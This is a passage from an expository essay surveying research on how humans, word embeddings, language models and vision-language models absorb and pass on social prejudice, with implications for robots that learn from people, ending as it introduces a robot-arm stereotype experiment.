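When asked how often each player had shared, observers also gave higher figures for the group their demonstrators preferred, although the two groups had shared equally. In the first experiment, observers also estimated how often the demonstrator had picked each player. They had noticed the demonstrators' preference for generous players but, on average, not their preference for a group. Observers' own choices were more closely related to their mistaken memories of sharing than to their impressions of the demonstrator.

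This is misattribution, because the observers mistook someone's preference for a fact about the people that person preferred. The error is hard for observers to correct in themselves because they think they are rewarding generosity. A trainee who sat beside the receptionist for a month might leave with the same preference for group A and sincerely attribute it to how the visitors behaved.

### How being chosen becomes being valued

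Schultner and colleagues explain the result with a learning rule. Q is the value that an observer attaches to a player, and it changes after each round:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q) + κ(A − Q)

R is 1 if the player shares and 0 if not. A is 1 if the demonstrator picks the player and 0 if they pick the other one. The numbers α and κ, both between 0 and 1, set how far Q moves in response to R and A, respectively. The α term is ordinary learning from outcomes. The κ term, called value shaping, treats being picked as if it were a reward.

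Suppose two players each share on half the rounds, the observer sees every outcome, and the demonstrator picks the first player 65% of the time and the second 35%. Let α be 0.2 and κ be 0.1. Each value settles around the point where the two terms cancel out on average, which is

Q = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × A) / 0.3

where A now stands for how often the demonstrator picks the player. For the first player this gives 0.55, and for the second 0.45. The observer now values one player more than the other with no difference in conduct behind it. Watching for longer doesn't help, because every new choice by the demonstrator pushes the values apart again. If the observer then chooses by the noisy-choice formula with a β of 4.5, this gap is enough to make him pick the first player about 61% of the time.

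Setting either κ or α to zero in the same rule gives a simpler learner. With κ at zero, the observer learns only from outcomes, and both values settle at 0.5. With α at zero, the observer ignores outcomes and the values settle at 0.65 and 0.35, which reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly, as an imitation learner would. In the first experiment, a model with both terms fitted people's choices better than a model with either one alone, and outcomes had about twice as much influence as the demonstrator's choices. The fit was somewhat better still if each choice changed the value of the player's whole group, not just of that player. This suggests that watching how someone treated individuals left observers with an attitude to the group, although the statistical evidence for this effect on the group is modest.

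The idea of value shaping comes from earlier work on imitation. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose between abstract symbols that won or lost points, and sometimes let them watch another player choose without seeing the result. They compared three explanations of how people used what they saw:

- The observed choice briefly tilts the learner's next decision and leaves no lasting trace.
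- The learner works out what the other player values, by inverse reinforcement learning, and consults that estimate when choosing.
- The observed choice directly raises the value that the learner attaches to the symbol.

The last of these fitted best in experiments with 24 and 44 people, and again in a separate one with 302.

This limits what we can infer about robots from the human results. In an assistance game, the robot treats what it learns about the receptionist's wishes as a conclusion about him. If Najar and colleagues are right, people in these tasks don't keep a separate record of what the other person wants, and just remember A as worth more. A robot that keeps a separate record could avoid this particular mistake.

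### Full information, computers and clever demonstrators

Schultner and colleagues tested whether incomplete information could explain what the observers did. Observers saw a player's response only when the demonstrator picked that player, so they saw somewhat less of the unfavoured group and might have missed some of its generosity. The researchers had 339 people watch highly biased demonstrators and let some of them see what both players would have done on every round. The extra information made no detectable difference, as the learning rule predicts for any κ above zero. This also suggests that a fuller record of how visitors behave would not by itself protect a learner that counts the receptionist's choices as evidence about the visitors.

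Another 364 people watched either a human demonstrator or a computer that supposedly made "randomly determined selections". In both cases, the choices came from highly biased people. Observers also acquired the preference from the computer, possibly more strongly than from the human, though that difference could be due to chance. This time they noticed that the demonstrator favoured one group, but this was evidently not enough to make them discount the bias, because they still misremembered that group as more generous.

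The learners in the computer experiment were people, so the result is not evidence about robots that learn. It does suggest that people could pick up a prejudice by watching a biased robot. To explain the result, Schultner and colleagues propose that people may treat the computer as if it had a mind, or may pay more attention to whoever it selects.

In the last of the six experiments, 303 people learned beforehand that their demonstrator had scored either above or below average on a reasoning task. The correlation between the demonstrator's and observer's bias was 0.51 when the demonstrator had reportedly scored above average and 0.30 when the score was below average. Observers apparently assumed that a clever person had good reasons for their choices, although being good at a reasoning task does not make someone fair. Najar and colleagues similarly found that people imitated players who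 picked the better symbol 80% of the time and disregarded those who picked it 20% of the time. However, their participants could compare the other player's choices with points they had won themselves, while Schultner's observers had no such check as they watched.

A robot using the noisy-choice formula would react the opposite way, because a higher β makes it infer a smaller preference from the same 70%.

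### From a stereotype to somebody who never heard it

A companion paper, *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* (Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues, 2024), examines a possible source of the demonstrators' bias. It reports eight experiments on how reading a stereotype affects what people learn from dealing with a group directly. Participants read descriptions of the groups and then played the sharing game themselves for 160 rounds. They ended up preferring the group described more favorably, even though they could see that both groups shared equally and they would have earned more by judging each player individually.

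People seem to have started with a lower expectation of the disparaged group and then been too slow to raise it when its members shared. As a made-up example of how these two effects combine, suppose someone expects a player to share 30% of the time and the player actually shares 50%. If each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the expectation rises to about 48% after twenty rounds. If each round closes only a fiftieth, it is still below 37%. A robot whose planner has absorbed a stereotype from text would also start with a low expectation, but how fast it corrects itself depends on the learning method its designers choose.

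Telling people to ignore the stereotype didn't work. In one experiment, 106 participants learned that the descriptions were unreliable and that they should attend only to how each player behaved. In another, 154 participants also had to pass a quiz on these instructions before playing. Both groups still preferred the players with flattering descriptions and reported that those players had shared more.

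The researchers did not detect the same bias when people could take their time. After the sharing game, 87 participants chose, with no deadline, which of ten amounts of their winnings to entrust to each player. The amounts depended on how generous the player had been, with no reliable effect of the group. A robot that watched only the two-second choices would have inferred more bias in these people than one that watched them decide how much to entrust.

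Schultner and colleagues tested whether the bias would spread by showing recordings of these direct learners to observers who knew nothing about the descriptions. In one experiment, 124 observers acquired the preference. In another, 154 observers acquired it by watching the learners who had passed the quiz on ignoring stereotypes and had been trying to disregard them.

This is perhaps the most important result for robotics because it concerns the recordings as well as the viewers. A demonstrator's choices contained enough information for a newcomer to infer a group preference that the demonstrator had tried to avoid. An engineer who collected demonstrations from well-meaning people and told them to be fair could still end up with biased data.

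It is less clear how much of the preference passes from one person to the next. The observers of highly biased demonstrators chose the flattered group almost as often as the demonstrators had. But in the companion experiments, the estimated effect of group on the observers' choices was less than half its effect on the demonstrators' choices (0.32 against 0.79 in one pair of experiments, 0.19 against 0.44 in the other). If the effect shrank that much with each new observer, the preference would fade after a few people. Both papers suggest that prejudice could spread through a community by observation, but neither reports results beyond the first observer.

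All these results come from a very simple game with avatars, points and two groups that meant nothing to the observers. People who watch real encounters also notice smiles, hesitation and tone of voice, which could strengthen the transfer of prejudice. They also know more about the groups, which could strengthen or weaken it.

### Software trained on biased judgements

No published experiment seems to have trained a robot on deliberately prejudiced demonstrations and then measured how it treated the favored and disfavored groups. The closest experiments used software instead. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, the programs that score answers in chatbot training. The reward models were trained on gender-biased labels marking which of several answers was preferable. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. Much less of it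 reached the trained model when the reward was a weighted sum of scores on written criteria.

The result concerns text, so it doesn't show how a robot would act physically. But a robot that learns its objective from people's comparisons has to go through the same step.

Agan and colleagues' experiments on film recommendations used real choices instead of labels with a known bias. The algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured a person's own group more than the algorithm trained on unhurried choices did. The researchers tested both algorithms on the same people, whose choices were not used in training, so any difference in the rankings had to come from the training choices. The algorithms used ten pieces of information, including the race and gender of the person recommending the film and of the person choosing.

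An algorithm like this pools everyone's choices, so if some users avoid recommendations from another group, it may rank those recommendations lower for users who don't avoid them. The same could happen with household robots if a manufacturer trained them all on recordings from many homes. Maria's robot might treat a courier coldly because of how people in other houses treated their couriers.

The ranking can then affect what people choose. In a further experiment, Agan and colleagues found that people chose more of their own group's recommendations when the list was ranked by an algorithm trained on hurried choices than when it was in random order. Among 104 American Facebook users, friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts the user had reacted to or commented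 on. If Facebook trains on those reactions, its training data is further from what people say they want than its ranking is. Agan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since people may react to a post for reasons other than wanting to see it.

The evidence that Facebook's two algorithms differ is also stronger in the United States than in India. In the American data, the News Feed ranked posts by people in the user's own group about 1.2 places higher than posts by others that the user wanted to see just as much, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 0.2 places in the friend suggestions. The Indian study, which had only 200 participants, found a gap of 1.1 places in the News Feed but couldn't rule out one of 0.8 places in the friend suggestions.

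The laboratory finding also needs repeating, because hurrying had no detectable effect on the white men in the second film experiment. In 2025 Agan and colleagues registered two larger versions with 1,600 white men each. One keeps the five-minute limit for hurried participants and the other cuts it to one minute, because nobody knows how short the limit must be to make people choose automatically. The registration reports no results.

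### When the learner is more biased than its teachers

A learner can also exaggerate a bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an example with a bias unrelated to social groups. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set was on the whole more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 judgements answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When 50 other people learned from the same kind of judgements, they answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original 53%.

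Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was relying on the bias because the judgements were otherwise hard to predict. To test this, they trained it again on labels that had the same slight bias but were either nearly all correct or completely random.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | "More sad" labels above 50% | Network's "more sad" answers above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
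| Correct answers, with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With nearly correct labels, the network did best by looking at the faces, and its bias stayed at 3 points. With random labels, the faces didn't help, so its best guess was always the slightly more common answer, and it called every set sad. People's judgements fell in between. This resembles the sharpening that turns the receptionist's 70% into a fixed rule, but here the size of the effect depends on how much else in the data helps to predict the answer. If the advice office records hardly anything about what visitors need, a network trained on those records has little except who usually goes first to base its predictions on.

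The exaggerated bias then spread back to people. Participants who saw the network's answer after judging each set of faces went from calling 49.9% of sets sad to 56.3% on average, and to 61% by the end. They made these judgements before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they were not simply deferring to it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The experiment shows how a machine could strengthen a slight human bias and pass it back to people, though a tendency to see faces as sad is not a prejudice, and people might resist a prejudice more.

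### Carrying a learned value into a new task

A robot can apply an inferred objective in places where it has never watched anyone. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a social value carries over in this way. They had 300 Americans, 190 White and 110 Latino, play a cooking game beside another chef whose onions were much further from the stove. Players could pass the other chef an onion, but doing so took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, Latino players passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players passed 0.14.

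The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to each group's play. The objective learned from Latino players put a higher value on the other chef having an onion. An agent with that objective still valued sharing more in six new kitchen layouts. It also gave more away in a different game, where it chose at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent.

Oliveira and colleagues tested generosity, not prejudice, and the objective did not take into account who the other chef was. If it had, a reluctance to help certain people could presumably have carried over from the kitchen to the money game in the same way. The researchers warn that their method could learn stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination wherever these are common.

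For the step to the new game, the team also had to decide by hand that an onion in the first game corresponded to money in the second. They did not check whether White and Latino people would really differ in how much money they donated. Players within each group also differed from one another far more than the two group averages differed, so an agent that treats every Latino user as the average Latino player would be stereotyping them.

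### Agents that learn from one another

Robots may also learn from other robots. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated 100 simple agents that could copy successful ones, and prejudice spread among them without any human example. In each generation, the agents played 5,000 rounds of a game in which one agent could accept a loss to give another a larger gain. Giving improved an agent's reputation, and agents came to give only to those whose reputation was at least as good as their own.

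Each agent also had a prejudice level p between 0 and 1 and multiplied the reputation of anyone outside its group by 1 − p. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 3 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. If p is 0, the agent gives, but if p is 0.5, it counts the outsider's 4 as 2 and refuses. Its own group regards the refusal as justified, and its reputation there doesn't suffer.

All the agents started with p at 0. After each generation, some agents copied another's strategy, most often that of the highest-scoring agents, and occasional random changes introduced a little prejudice. Prejudiced agents kept what they would otherwise have given to outsiders. Once there were enough of them, unprejudiced agents did worse because they gave to outsiders who gave nothing back. When agents could also evolve whom they dealt with and whom they copied, prejudice took hold within 10,000 generations.

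Prejudice stayed low when nine out of ten encounters were with outsiders and agents therefore needed a good reputation among them. It was also lower when agents copied from the whole population rather than just their own group. Agents did not need prejudice to cooperate. Cooperation could reach about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 both in a well-mixed population, where average prejudice was below 0.1, and in an inward-looking one, where it was between 0.6 and 0.7. Once every agent was prejudiced, prejudice declined only when agents dealt overwhelmingly with outsiders, and it declined further when there were more separate sub-populations.

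Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice doesn't require sophisticated thinking and could arise among autonomous machines. But two design choices favored prejudice in their simulation. First, every agent had a prejudice setting whose lowest value was zero, so the first random changes could only raise it. That can't be the whole explanation, because prejudice stayed low in the well-mixed populations, which had the same setting. Second, donors lost 70% of what recipients gained, and the researchers say that there would be less prejudice if donors lost less. The simulation is closer to delivery robots from rival companies that can lend one another battery power and copy the settings of whichever robots do best. It is a poor model of a robot at the advice office, which learns from a person and has no reputation to protect.

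## What prejudice do machines absorb from text and captioned images?

A camera at the advice office records whom the receptionist helps first, but not what the visitors later say about him. Writing often records both what people do and what others think of it, which is why Russell wanted robots to read. A novelist can describe a landlord turning a family away and then show at length how wrong he was. A careful reader would learn that people are prejudiced and that many of them disapprove of prejudice, sometimes including their own.

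How much of that disapproval reaches a machine depends on how the machine uses the text.

### Turning stories into rewards

In 2016, the year of Russell's proposal, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented Quixote, a system that learned acceptable behaviour from stories. The university's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot sent to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The quickest way is to rob the pharmacy, but stories about people queuing and paying would steer the robot away from that.

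*Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes a way to turn stories into rewards for an agent. People write short stories about a task, and software groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as withdrawing money, and discards sentences that fit no group. It then arranges the events in a tree in which every path is one acceptable story. The agent earns points each time it performs the next event on a path and loses a point for any other step. Events that appear in more of the stories earn more points. In the published test, an event found in every story was worth 10 points and an event found in half of them was worth 5.

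The researchers tested the agent in a simulated town with a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy, and they wrote all 213 stories themselves. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, paid for the drugs and went home. When the researchers deleted the reward for withdrawing money or for buying the drugs, the agent stole instead, because it had learned that paying earns points but not why theft is wrong.

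Stories about the advice office would pass on its habits in the same way. If the visitor from group A goes first in 70% of them, the agent would earn 7 points for helping A first and 3 for helping B first, so it would help A first every time. Quixote keeps the characters' actions but loses most of the opinions about them, so if one storyteller remarked that this was unfair, the remark would probably match no event and be discarded.

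Riedl and Harrison acknowledged that the values would be local, describing a machine that "has adopted the values implicit to a particular culture or society" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?*). In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It*, Riedl said he was "very uncomfortable with curation", because a curator claims to know better than society what is right. He wanted to include every available story and look for the "average behavior". Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist, told the magazine that he saw no way to avoid filtering and that the choice of stories was a political question. Averaging protects against the prejudices of a single curator, but not against those that most of the storytellers share.

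Later researchers turned to stories that label behavior as good or bad. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) points out that commissioning stories is expensive and looks for existing ones. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) uses a comic strip from the American children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. This is closer to what Russell had in mind, although the judgments all come from one magazine.

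### Words known by the company they keep

Most systems that learn from text get no verdicts from people. A simple system of this kind learns word vectors, which are lists of perhaps 300 numbers that each represent a word as a point in space. The software adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. "Coffee" ends up near "tea" because people write both of them near "cup" and "hot". Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

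Word vectors absorb prejudice in the same way. If writers often mention a region near words for crime, the region's vector moves towards those words. Condemning the prejudice does little to prevent this, because the method counts neighbouring words regardless of what the sentence asserts. The sentence "it is a lie that people from there are thieves" still puts the region near "thieves".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017, adapted a psychological test to measure such associations. In the Implicit Association Test, people pair up categories as fast as they can, and they respond faster when the two categories seem to belong together. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as names typical of two groups, and two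 sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words P and unpleasant words U. For each target word w,

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in P − average cosine of w with the words in U

and the size of the effect is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose one name in X has an average cosine of 0.25 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, so its s is 0.10. The other name in X has an s of 0.06, and the two names in Y have 0.02 and −0.02. The average s is 0.08 for X and 0 for Y, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.045, so d is about 1.8. When the two sets are the same size, d cannot be higher than 2.

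The value of d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the association is. If every s in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8. The test also checks whether chance could explain the result, by reshuffling the words between the two sets and counting how often a random split produces a difference as large. Four names can be divided evenly between two sets in only six ways, so a result like this one would come up by chance one time in six. Caliskan and colleagues used larger sets, with between 6 and 32 target words in each.

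They applied the test to vectors that other researchers had computed from 840 billion words of web text, and found every association they looked for.

| Association | d in people | d in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
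| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the people's scores come from variation in reaction times and the vectors' scores come from variation among words. But nobody deliberately put these associations into the vectors, which contain only information about which words occur together.

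Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which researchers answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical résumés under different names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the word vectors, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words. This match doesn't establish that employers learned their prejudice from language, but Caliskan and colleagues argue that researchers should rule out that explanation before proposing a more complicated one.

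### Associations that are also facts

The same vectors contain much accurate information. Caliskan and colleagues measured how closely the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. In a blog post about the work, Bryson (2017) stressed that the representations behind the stereotypes about men and women are the same ones that match the facts.

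The closeness of "nurse" and "woman" has at least two sources. Some writers report that most nurses are women, and some assume that nursing is what women are for. Both raise the cosine similarity between the two words, and the statistics do not show how much each contributed. A labour survey can confirm the share of nurses who are women, but the judgement that some people's names are unpleasant is not a fact that any survey could confirm.

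An accurate association can still lead to unfair treatment. About 87% of American nurses are women, and a hospital robot that relied on this figure would repeatedly mistake male nurses for visitors. That would be what Phelps described as statistical discrimination. When a figure results from past discrimination, a machine that acts on it also helps preserve the disparity.

Other researchers have questioned what the test measures. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) objects that the word lists are usually short and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. The result on names seems to hold with longer lists, since *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reproduced it with a much larger vocabulary of emotional words, though it found no clear difference in how positive men's and women's names were. According to *Can We Derive Explicit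 and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019), the test also mixes open and unspoken prejudice. For example, a web page of insults and a thousand polite rejection letters could move a name in the same direction.

### Language models that give the right answer

Language models process whole sentences, so they can distinguish an accusation from its denial, and their training text also includes condemnations of prejudice. Training on human feedback further discourages openly prejudiced answers. The models now usually give a fair-minded reply when asked about a group, so several studies have looked for prejudice without asking about it directly.

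The best-known study concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King published it in *Nature* in 2024, and it tested models that are now old, which Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists as GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5. The researchers gave each model pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* reports that models asked directly about Black people produced words like "brilliant" and "intelligent". They produced words like "suspicious" and "ignorant" for the texts in dialect. These associations with dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in Americans, and were closest to those recorded before the civil rights movement.

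The models then made hypothetical decisions about the writers. In one task, they matched the writers to jobs from a list of more than 80 that people had rated for prestige, according to Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*. The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a statement in one dialect or the other, they convicted 68.7% of those who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the crime was murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of the others.

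Training with human feedback reduced open racism in language models but had no effect on their prejudice against African American English, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. A company that checked only the models' direct answers about race would have concluded that the training had worked.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the word association test for models whose vectors outsiders can't inspect. They gave a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words, such as "salary", "office", "wedding" and "children", and asked it to write one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means every word went to the name the stereotype predicts, and 0 means there was no pattern. In a second test, the model made decisions about the two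 people, such as which should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings.

One study tested eight models for 21 stereotypes involving race, gender, religion and health. The models had done well on standard bias tests, but they showed widespread stereotyping. The study had them compare two people because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal more prejudice than separate assessments. This matters for robots, which constantly have to choose between people. A robot may treat two couriers equally well when it can offer both a drink, but show prejudice when only one cup is left.

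These results need careful reading because a word game gives a model little information. When a model is told to put either Ben or Julia after "wedding", the stereotype is almost its only clue to what the questioner wants. A model that follows the stereotype there might ignore it when it has two full job applications. The decision test partly answers this objection, but its scenarios also contain little information about the candidates besides their names.

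The word "implicit" also needs care when applied to language models. In psychology, it describes associations that people may be unaware of or unwilling to admit. A model's polite answer and its biased choice are both outputs, produced under different prompts, and there is no more reason to treat one as the model's real view than the other. But if a robot serves someone last because of the biased choice, that choice matters more to that person than the polite answer.

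### The price of a life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a consistent set of values. They gave models many pairs of outcomes and made them choose the one they preferred from each pair. From these choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more reliably the model prefers that outcome. The method is similar to the noisy-choice model, but the choices come from a language model instead of the receptionist.

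The researchers varied the number of people in each outcome, which let them calculate an exchange rate between lives in different countries. If a model is as likely to choose saving ten people in one country as saving one person in another, its choices value a life in the second country at ten times a life in the first. In the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, roughly ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question would presumably have been that all lives are equally valuable. Its choices also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

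The direction of the ranking is surprising, because so much English text is by and about Americans. A model that had simply absorbed its writers' loyalties should put Americans first. Perhaps the training against prejudice overcorrected, or perhaps the model treated nationality as a clue to who most needs help. The model's choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave about people.

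The forced-choice format may also create some of the effect. If a model considers two outcomes equally good but has to name one, any slight influence will sway its choice, and the fitted utilities then express that slight tendency as an exchange rate. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences researchers attribute to language models are unstable and can change with small changes in how the questions are presented. The exchange rates are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's forced choices were not neutral about nationality, but much weaker evidence of how the model would spend a real ambulance budget.

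### Do refusals hide bias from tests?

A robot also needs to interpret images from its camera, and it can do this with a vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together. Many of these models learn from captioned images. Training moves the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other pictures' captions. If the people in photographs captioned "nurse" are mostly women, the vector for "nurse" will move closer to the vectors for women's faces.

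Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, applied the idea of the word association test to these vectors. For each of 150 phrases about work and everyday activities, they compared the average cosine similarity to photographs of men with the average to photographs of women. They report associations nearly twice as large as those they got after shuffling the photographs between the two groups. However, several of the paper's confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates, so the figures are not a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

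Prejudice is harder to measure in newer models that can hold a conversation about a picture, because they often decline to answer the test questions. The usual test shows the model a photograph of a person and asks something like whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried 300 such questions from each of four published tests. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%. Three freely available models refused between 35% and 94% of the time.

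Refusing to guess is usually the right response, since nobody can tell a CEO from a secretary by looking at a face. But when a model refuses, a test that counts stereotyped answers has almost no answers to count, so a low score is very weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A household robot carrying a tray of cups into a room can't refuse in the same way, because it has to serve someone first.

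Hirota and colleagues avoided the refusals by making requests unrelated to the photograph. They attached a photo of a face with a note saying it was the user's, then asked for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term, or the answer to an exam question. No model refused. They scored how much the results differed between users of different genders and races, from 0 (no difference) to 100.

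All 20 models tested scored above zero on every reported task. The differences were largest in the stories, where characters were more often mechanics when the user looked male and nurses when the user looked female, and more often lawyers for White users and health workers for Black users. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race in the stories, but only 0.5 and 0.4 on the exam questions. These scores cannot fall below zero, so even a perfectly fair model would score slightly above it by chance. The small scores are therefore weak evidence of bias, but the story scores are too large to attribute to chance.

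A model may give the hero of a story the user's gender, which Hirota and colleagues accept as harmless personalisation. If it then picks a job to suit that gender, it introduces a stereotype, though one might object that a story about a nurse harms nobody. It is harder to excuse Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to explain physics in more difficult terms to White users than to others, since a person's face doesn't show how much physics they know.

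A model's score on one task barely predicted its score on another, with correlations between tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. A good score for exam answers is therefore almost useless for predicting how a model will do on stories, and presumably of little use for predicting whom a robot would approach first.

### What the model leaves unsaid

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) examined the internal workings of four small, freely available models. They used over 800 generated pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible because they were faceless, in full protective gear or turned away. When asked what the person was doing, three models almost always gave gender-neutral answers, such as "the person is arranging flowers". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male.

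The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the person was male or female. All four labeled every firefighter male, as a stereotype would predict. But they also labeled 72–97% of the babysitters male and 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only group that all four models labeled mostly female. Three of the four also labeled most nurses female.

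A search for stereotypes would miss this bias, because a model that followed the stereotype would call the hairdresser a woman. To find out what happened to the stereotype, Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured whether the model's internal representation of each picture was closer to words like "father" and "boy" or to words like "mother" and "girl". They repeated the measurement at successive layers, the stages through which a model processes its input. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representation leaned female in the middle layers, but this leaning collapsed before the model produced its answer, while male leanings lasted to the end.

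A representation can be close to a word without that closeness causing the model's answer, so the researchers tested for causation by altering the representations directly. Removing the female direction from the middle layers made the models answer "female" less often, and adding it could change a "male" answer to "female". Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink in the picture also more than doubled the models' leaning toward "female".

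An associated word can thus be active inside a model that never outputs it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues worry about this because other software, such as image search and recruitment tools, often uses a model's internal representations instead of its polite written output. Some robot controllers similarly turn such representations into movements.

A model's bias depends on the examples it has just seen as well as on its training. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models a few worked examples before each question, a common way to show a model what to do. In one task, the models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a professional shown at work. One model, MiniCPM, initially made errors on women 27.5 percentage points more often than on men. After eight examples showing only women, it made errors on men 27.2 points more often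 than on women.

Examples of one gender mostly worsened the results for the other. The effect appeared in captions and pronouns, but the researchers did not find it when models answered general questions about a picture. The standard measures of caption quality hardly changed even as the bias did. A robot that starts the day with a few recordings from one household could pick up a bias from them in the same way, and a routine performance check might not reveal it.

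### Why fair speech can leave choices unchanged

The people who rate a model's answers usually see them one at a time or in pairs. They can easily reject an insult, but unequal treatment is much harder to see because it shows up only when many answers are compared. In the mock murder trials, the death sentence was about five percentage points more common for speakers of African American English. A rater who read a single verdict would have no reason to mark it down for prejudice.

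Training also changes a model most in the situations it covers. When raters ask about racial groups, the model learns how to answer such questions. It may still respond to dialect, interpret photographs or choose which visitor to help first much as it did before, unless the training includes those tasks too. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original version also preserves any behavior that the ratings give no reason to change.

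Marin-Llobet and colleagues could check part of this directly, because one of their models is also available in its version from before instruction training. The female leaning already appeared and faded in that earlier version, though more mildly. Instruction training apparently strengthened the pattern instead of creating or removing it.

The problem can be reduced. In Hirota and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had lower story scores than GPT-4o, down from 26.3 to 14.5 for gender and from 21.2 to 16.8 for race. The four commercial models averaged 19.0 in the stories, compared with 29.3 for the sixteen freely available ones. These tasks don't involve giving an opinion about any group, so the improvement cannot come only from more tactful answers to direct questions.

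Newer models are not always better, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for gender in the stories, 21.6 against 14.3, though somewhat lower for race. Larger models were not reliably fairer, and Gemma 3, whose developers report safety training, often did worse than models without any. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the commercial models benefit from teams that keep finding and correcting problems after release. That is plausible, but the companies disclose too little about their training for the comparison to test it. All four commercial models are older than those that now control robots, so their scores can't be applied to a robot in Maria's kitchen.

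## Do robots built on these models treat people differently?

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first experiment on whether existing robot software acts on stereotypes in a model it relies on. They tested a published program that controls a robot arm in response to written commands. Its developers had trained it by imitation on ten tabletop tasks, such as packing objects into boxes. To connect words with objects, it used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match captions with images from the internet.

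The program receives an overhead picture of the table and a command such as "pack the blue ball in the brown box". It predicts where the arm should grasp and where it should let go. If the command is to pack "the doctor" and the objects have faces on them, CLIP's associations between faces and words can influence what the arm picks up.

### Blocks with faces on them

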